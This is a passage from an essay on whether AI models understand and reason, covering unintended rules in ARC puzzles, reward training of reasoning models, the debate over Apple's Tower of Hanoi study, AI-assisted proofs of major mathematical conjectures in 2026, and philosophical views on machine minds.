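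Defenders can reply that a rule that fits all the examples is still an abstraction, and that calling it unintended only means the puzzle's author had a different one in mind. Two or three examples never determine a single rule. Mitchell's group accepts much of this. Beger and colleagues write that they don't consider such rules incorrect, and *PotARCin* acknowledges that a pair it marks as breaking the rule might obey another rule that fits the examples equally well.

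There is also evidence that models form real abstractions that differ from the designers'. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles around the same 16 concepts and recorded the internal activations of several models with downloadable weights. They measured how often a puzzle's activations were more similar to those of another puzzle of the same kind than to those of a puzzle of a different kind. Guessing would give 50%. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 65% when "kind" meant the designers' concept, such as inside and outside, and 73% when it meant the operation the puzzle required, such as moving or recolouring an object. That figure hardly fell when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The researchers haven't yet shown that the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

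One way to rank rules that fit equally well is by length. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program that looks for the shortest description of the examples and uses no neural network. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. "Take the middle colour" is clearly shorter than "count the numbers, sort them and take the second smallest". But a rule's length depends on the starting vocabulary. "Remove the top object" is short for anyone who already sees objects, while a system that starts from cells and numbers first has to define an object. Chollet chose puzzles that are simple in the human vocabulary, so a preference for the intended rule is partly a preference for thinking as people do.

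The better objection to Claude's rule is that it depends on something irrelevant. If red had a different code number, the rule would pick a different colour even though the picture hadn't changed. A rule like that will fail on new cases of the same puzzle, and we can observe this without knowing what the puzzle's author intended. Mondorf and colleagues gave ten test grids per puzzle instead of the usual one to three. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested, got at least one grid right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Some of those failures will be slips, since even a solver with the right rule can miscopy a cell. A small network trained only on these puzzles did much better with more examples, solving all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles after three examples each and for 58% after 24. With only three examples, many rules fit, and the network had little basis for choosing one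 that would work on new grids.

An unintended rule can still be a good abstraction, and some of the models' unintended rules probably were. Rules that rely on code numbers or on a coincidence in the examples are not good abstractions, but on a single test grid they often give the same answer as a good abstraction would.

### The newest models

The study of stated rules used models from the first half of 2025, and the five-part tests used models from early 2026. Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it isn't known how often their correct grids come from unintended rules.

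ARC-AGI-3 provides some indirect evidence. A player has to act on its idea of how a game works, level after level, so a rule that fits by coincidence will soon cause mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's notes from the standard setup are also better evidence than the rules in the ConceptARC study, because the model needed them to keep playing. One note gives the player's position, what it is carrying (nothing) and the direction it is facing (west). Others list the length of each moving part of a machine and the order in which to extend and retract the parts. The notes track objects and what they do, as a person would, whereas the models of 2025 often wrote about cells, rows and numbers.

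Astra's two scores also illustrate the difference between competence and performance. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could keep only its notes, and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning, so most of its failures in the standard setup came from losing what it had already worked out.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model builds symbolic models of the games, and says the key question is how robust that ability is. The games are only a partial test of this because, as ARC Prize itself points out, they have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance.

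## Reasoning models and mathematical discovery, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's o3, which did far better than earlier models on the ARC puzzles, is a reasoning model. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024, and other companies soon released their own. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, then train it further for a different goal, so it isn't obvious that objections to pattern prediction still apply. In 2026 such models also began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have been in their training data because nobody had written them down.

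### Training by reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe with its model R1 in January 2025. Take a contest problem whose answer is 204. The model writes, say, eight attempts, each a long chain of steps with a final answer. A simple program gives an attempt a reward r of 1 if it ends in 204 and 0 if it doesn't. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the others:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

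If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The optimizer makes every token in the right attempts slightly more probable and every token in the wrong ones slightly less probable, in proportion to these scores. Because nobody grades the individual steps, the optimizer also reinforces pointless detours in right attempts, but over many thousands of problems the steps that tend to lead to right answers gain the most.

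DeepSeek first tried this on a model without giving it a collection of worked solutions to imitate. The model received rewards only for right answers and for laying them out properly. During training, its share of right answers on a contest for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of steps also grew longer, and it began to go back and check its earlier work.

A reasoning model still writes one token at a time, but it is trained in two stages. Next-token training makes the model's probabilities match what people write, and reward training then makes outputs that succeed more probable. If most people who write about a problem make the same mistake, the model learns the mistake in the first stage and unlearns it in the second. "Pattern prediction" describes the second stage only loosely, because the model has no example text to match.

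How much the second stage adds is disputed. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training. The trained models did better on a single try, but the untrained ones often solved as many problems or more when they had hundreds of tries. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try solves it at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. On this evidence, reward training mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. In reply, researchers at Nvidia gave a model longer and more varied training, and it then solved some problems that the original never solved, however many tries it had.

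The distinction between making a model more reliable and giving it a new ability may matter less than it seems, because a model can complete long arguments only if its individual steps are reliable. A model that gets each step of a 100-step argument right half the time will complete the argument about once in 10^30 tries, which in practice means never. At 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time.

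Larson's premise that machine learning is induction fits next-token training better than reward training. Reward training is closer to David Miller's picture of knowledge, in which people guess and then reject the bad guesses, though the model's guesses are guided by the large amount of text it has already trained on. As Larson could reply, the model still generalises from which guesses worked before. But people learn from experience in much the same way, so induction in this broad sense does not separate machines from people.

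Mitchell's objection does not depend on how a model is trained, but much of her evidence came from models without this training, so researchers have to collect new evidence from models that have it.

### Apple's towers

In June 2025 a group at Apple that included Iman Mirzadeh, who had led the study with the small kiwis, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The group tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty it could raise gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 and 10 need 1,023.

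On the easiest versions, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models and wrote less. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds failed completely, which the paper called a "complete accuracy collapse". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes the phrase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that point on the Tower of Hanoi at around ten discs. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of steps, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

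Success also varied between puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. The group suspected that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles in training.

Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the river crossing puzzles had no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted the models as failing them. Lawsen noted that models had sometimes written that they would stop listing moves because the list was getting too long. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one.

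The point about impossible crossings is correct, but the one about output limits is weaker. At roughly ten tokens a move, ten discs take about 10,000 tokens, and Apple had allowed 64,000. Thirteen discs would take about 82,000 tokens and exceed the limit, but the models had already failed with fewer discs. The program is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors.

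Two later experiments distinguish better between the explanations. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept only the river crossings that have solutions, and found that models could solve some with more than 100 pairs of people. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight discs, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several runs.

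So a large part of the collapse came from small errors accumulating over a long list of moves. A solver who gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. A person writing out all those moves from memory would probably fail too, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle. The title claimed more than the experiments supported. But the drop in effort near the point of collapse is odd, and the replies don't explain it.

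### From olympiad medals to an open problem

A month after Apple's paper, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. The problems were new, so the answers can't have been in the models' training data. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which requires finding an ingenious way to tile a large grid.

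Ten months later a model found an ingenious construction for a problem that had been open for eighty years. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from a grid by choosing a longer distance between its points and then shrinking the grid until that distance was 1.

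On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 but sixteen at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrink the grid by √65 and those sixteen are at distance 1. The reason lies in factorising. If i is the square root of −1, the number a + bi can stand for the point (a, b), and 65 breaks up as

65 = (2 + i)(2 − i) × (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Taking one factor from each pair gives different numbers of the same size. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i are both √65 from zero. Each additional suitable prime, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours but also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger. The gain therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, and most experts agreed.

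OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its general-purpose models, not built for mathematics, had disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI had given the model the problem as part of a collection. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains and simplifies the proof.

Erdős had kept one number system and used more and more primes. The model kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems. In a suitable system, a single prime such as 101 breaks up into f pairs of factors, and f can be as large as one likes. With a free choice for each pair, the number of neighbours grows like u^f for some fixed u. The number of points needed also grows exponentially, at most like C^f. If u is above 1 after all costs, then

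u^f = (C^f)^δ, where δ = log u / log C

and each point has about n^δ neighbours, a fixed power of n, which is what Erdős thought impossible. In most sequences of number systems the costs grow too fast for this. The model used a theory from the 1960s, due to Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, which supplies an endless sequence in which they don't. The points live in a space of many dimensions, but one can keep a single coordinate of each and put them in the plane. In these number systems, a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so the distances survive.

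Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, had checked the proof at OpenAI's request and wrote that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Will Sawin then found that one prime was enough, and later showed that δ can be 0.014.

Sawin also explained why people might have missed the idea. Any single larger number system gives a result exactly as good as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems, but he stuck to ones of limited size because growing ones are so hard to control.

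### Proofs that nobody has digested

Some announced results were less new than this one. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Erdős, and that 14 of the solutions were already in earlier papers. But by the autumn, new results were coming faster than anyone could read them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that OpenAI released 372 at once on 6 October. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which says that good approximate answers to many problems are as hard to find as exact ones. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof seemed to come from "someone who's on psychedelics". Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991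 about how sharply waves can focus.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version. It treats each whole number x as prime with probability 1/ln x, which gives a predicted number of primes up to n. The hypothesis says that the true count differs from this prediction by not much more than √n. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, about 130 fewer than predicted, and √n is 1,000.

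Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis together with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. An older proof of a related theorem uses functions that are zero many times over at the same point, which have no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Guided by the simpler setting, Alpöge and Claude looked for the same effect by linking a known construction into a long chain, and Claude suggested its length.

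Written out, the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released it as 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had said one should ask of such a file:

- Does the formal statement mean what the theorem says?
- Does the code run?
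- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean?

The people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the next day, after several independently written programs had accepted it.

On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator sends some line into itself. The question was whether every reasonably tame operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space likewise sends some smaller part of the space, other than the single point zero, into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof,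 which passed three separate checkers.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, which a correct file nobody can follow does not do. Aaronson likewise expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they have reconstructed the ideas themselves. This is a fair complaint about what mathematics is for, but it concerns people's understanding of the proof and leaves open whether Claude understood it.

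Two items in Torres's survey bear more directly on the machines. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. Finding a flaw in someone else's long, unfamiliar argument is much closer to Turing's oral examination than producing one's own proof is. But Alexander Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof OpenAI published for a result about fluids did not match the written proof that came with it. Mitchell's group had found a similar gap in the grid puzzles, where a model could give the right answer with reasons other than the intended ones.

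### Whether these discoveries are abduction

Thinking of a proof, unlike checking one, is not deduction, and the May result is the best candidate so far for abduction in Larson's sense. Nobody gave the model the hypothesis. In the reasoning quoted by Alon and colleagues, the model wrote that the best arrangements might need numbers of "enormous" degree (roughly, numbers from very large number systems), that this could be "a source of possible counterexamples", and that number fields "deserve a closer look". At the crucial point it began a paragraph with "Suppose optimistically that" and worked out what would follow. This resembles Peirce's pattern of forming a hypothesis and then testing it. The answer was also not "in the data", as Larson says a machine's inferences must be, since the literature leaned toward the opposite answer.

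A defender of Larson can answer that mathematics is an unusually closed world, where the question is given, the rules never change, and one can check a guess without observing anything outside mathematics. The woman with the wet street has to notice that the street needs explaining, and almost anything might be relevant, including plumbing and parades. In a closed world, enough guessing and checking may take the place of insight. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He added that he wasn't saying this had happened.

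Gowers also suggested a way to measure how much insight a proof takes. Count the bits in the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is about

2^k + t

since an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is worth one bit, or rather more if everybody believes the conjecture. Gowers guessed that the whole series for this proof would be fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had assembled them and set them to look. Thomas Bloom put the model's success down to patience and a very wide knowledge of existing methods.

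Luck alone is a poor explanation. Arul Shankar, who studied the reasoning, reports that the model dropped most ideas quickly but worked methodically once it reached the right one, so it could apparently distinguish promising guesses from hopeless ones. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) also describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the same central idea without internet access, after 15 rounds of exploration in which the system carried its failed attempts forward. If patience and wide knowledge are enough to produce a good hypothesis, producing one takes no special kind of inference, as Larson's critics had said.

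*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) gives a narrower reading. Marcus stresses that a brilliant mathematician guided Claude for months, and that they relied on Lean and its library, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compares the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which didn't generalise to much else. His point about guidance is right for the Riemann hypothesis but not for the unit-distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved in one go and wrote up in ordinary prose. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI described its model as general. His point about checking is stronger, because reward training needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is missing in most areas of life.

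Larson's remaining claim is that machines can't do in an open world what they now do in mathematics. That may turn out to be true, but it no longer follows from the difference between induction and abduction. It now depends on how many things might be relevant and how hard it is to check a guess.

### Uneven ability

In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell asks how a system can exceed people at advanced mathematics and still sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. She uses the common phrase "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. A person's skill at one task usually predicts their skill at similar tasks, which is why exam results are useful to employers, but this often isn't true of AI systems. Her kiwi example is now out of date because leading models ignore clearly irrelevant details, but models from 2026 showed the same unevenness on the car wash question.

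Sutskever agrees with her about this, although he thinks prediction has given the models a real understanding of the world. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said in late 2025. In the same conversation he compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does well. His two views are compatible, because a model might represent a great deal about the world and still need far more examples than a person to learn each new thing.

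Mitchell also warns that benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job. Doing a job requires seeing how its tasks relate and adapting when something unexpected happens. She recalls Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply.

In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to meet this objection with the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that professionals had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

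The agent still fell short on most projects in the same month that a sister model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so its abilities are certainly uneven. But the index compares it with a different specialist for each project. Few human mathematicians could produce an architect's drawings or an animated film, and probably no single freelancer would reach 41% across so many trades. The score's rise over thirteen months also makes it risky to assume that any particular failure is permanent.

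### Libraries or minds

Mitchell is sympathetic to a proposal that would change the question. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that we should think of language models as akin to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know, rather than as agents. A market price, the clearest case, usefully sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, though it loses most of the detail and nobody thinks it understands anything. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

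Farrell and colleagues contrast this with how people and animals act on the world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could never do this, but they say enlarging present AI models won't achieve it. They also expect these AI models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training data or entirely new.

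The mathematics of 2026 fits part of this account well. The May result applied a theory from one field to a question in another, and Farrell and colleagues had suggested that models might find unprecedented connections of this kind. Victor Wang asked whether three mathematicians whose papers the model probably drew on had ever expected an AI company to use their work for a headline result. But the account doesn't explain how the model made the connection. A library can hold both Golod and Shafarevich's theorem and Erdős's problem, but someone still has to see that one bears on the other and write forty steps of argument without a mistake. A system can do this work, which a library can't, even if it depends entirely on human culture for its materials, as any mathematician does.

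In the TLS in 2025, Mitchell reviewed a book by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who holds that language models are minds of a strange new sort. Summerfield proposes a duck test, under which we should assume that something is a duck if it swims and quacks like one. Mitchell replies that people also thought ELIZA understood them, and that it would be odd to say the Library of Congress knows more than any human being. She also complains that Summerfield confuses whether a machine could ever think with whether today's language models do, and she doubts only that today's models think. In The Yale Review she asks for better tests and metaphors, and predicts neither success nor failure.

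### The defenders' current case

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models understand in much the same way as people. He says a model turns words into features, which interact to predict the next word, and his best guess is that brains do the same. He likes to cite a puzzle he adapted from one by Levesque, the inventor of the Winograd schemas. Some rooms are blue, some white and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. What should the owner do to have all the rooms white in two years? GPT-4 answered that he should paint the blue rooms white and that the yellow ones wouldn't need repainting because they would fade. One answer proves little, but a model that only matched words to similar texts would more probably have said to repaint every room that wasn't white.

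In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Sripada (2026) argues that machines can now arrange words to suit whatever anyone says to them, and can also reason generally. Descartes wrote in 1637 that no machine could do the first. Three centuries later, Noam Chomsky thought we were no closer to explaining how people do it, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor said the same of general reasoning, in which anything one knows might matter. Sripada adds that researchers can inspect, damage and retrain these machines. He thinks it likely, though not certain, that machines and people have arrived at some of the same principles.

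This is a strong existence proof that a mechanism with no mystery in its parts can produce open-ended conversation. Its likeness to people is more doubtful. The models whose answer was to walk to the car wash had the information that a car has to be there to be washed, but failed to use it at the right moment. Fodor thought nobody could explain how reasoning brings the relevant fact to bear.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions as well as understanding. They start from everyday observations, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question normally requires knowing something, knowing requires believing, and acting requires intending, so they infer the other mental states from such observations. They reject the objection that a model is "just"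 a next-token predictor, because one could equally say that a person is just a collection of cells. Nor do they think its mistakes refute their view, since people also make things up and reason badly.

They are right about the word "just", but their starting point is weak, because "answers questions" can describe a good deal or as little as a phone line giving the time. Drew McDermott's warning about a procedure named "UNDERSTAND" also applies, since whoever says that a model *answers* in the full sense has already granted most of what Mitchell disputes. We can safely infer that a person who answers also knows, because people's abilities usually come together. The uneven results of 2026 are a reason to check that inference separately for each ability in a machine, since it may well hold for number theory but not for running an errand.
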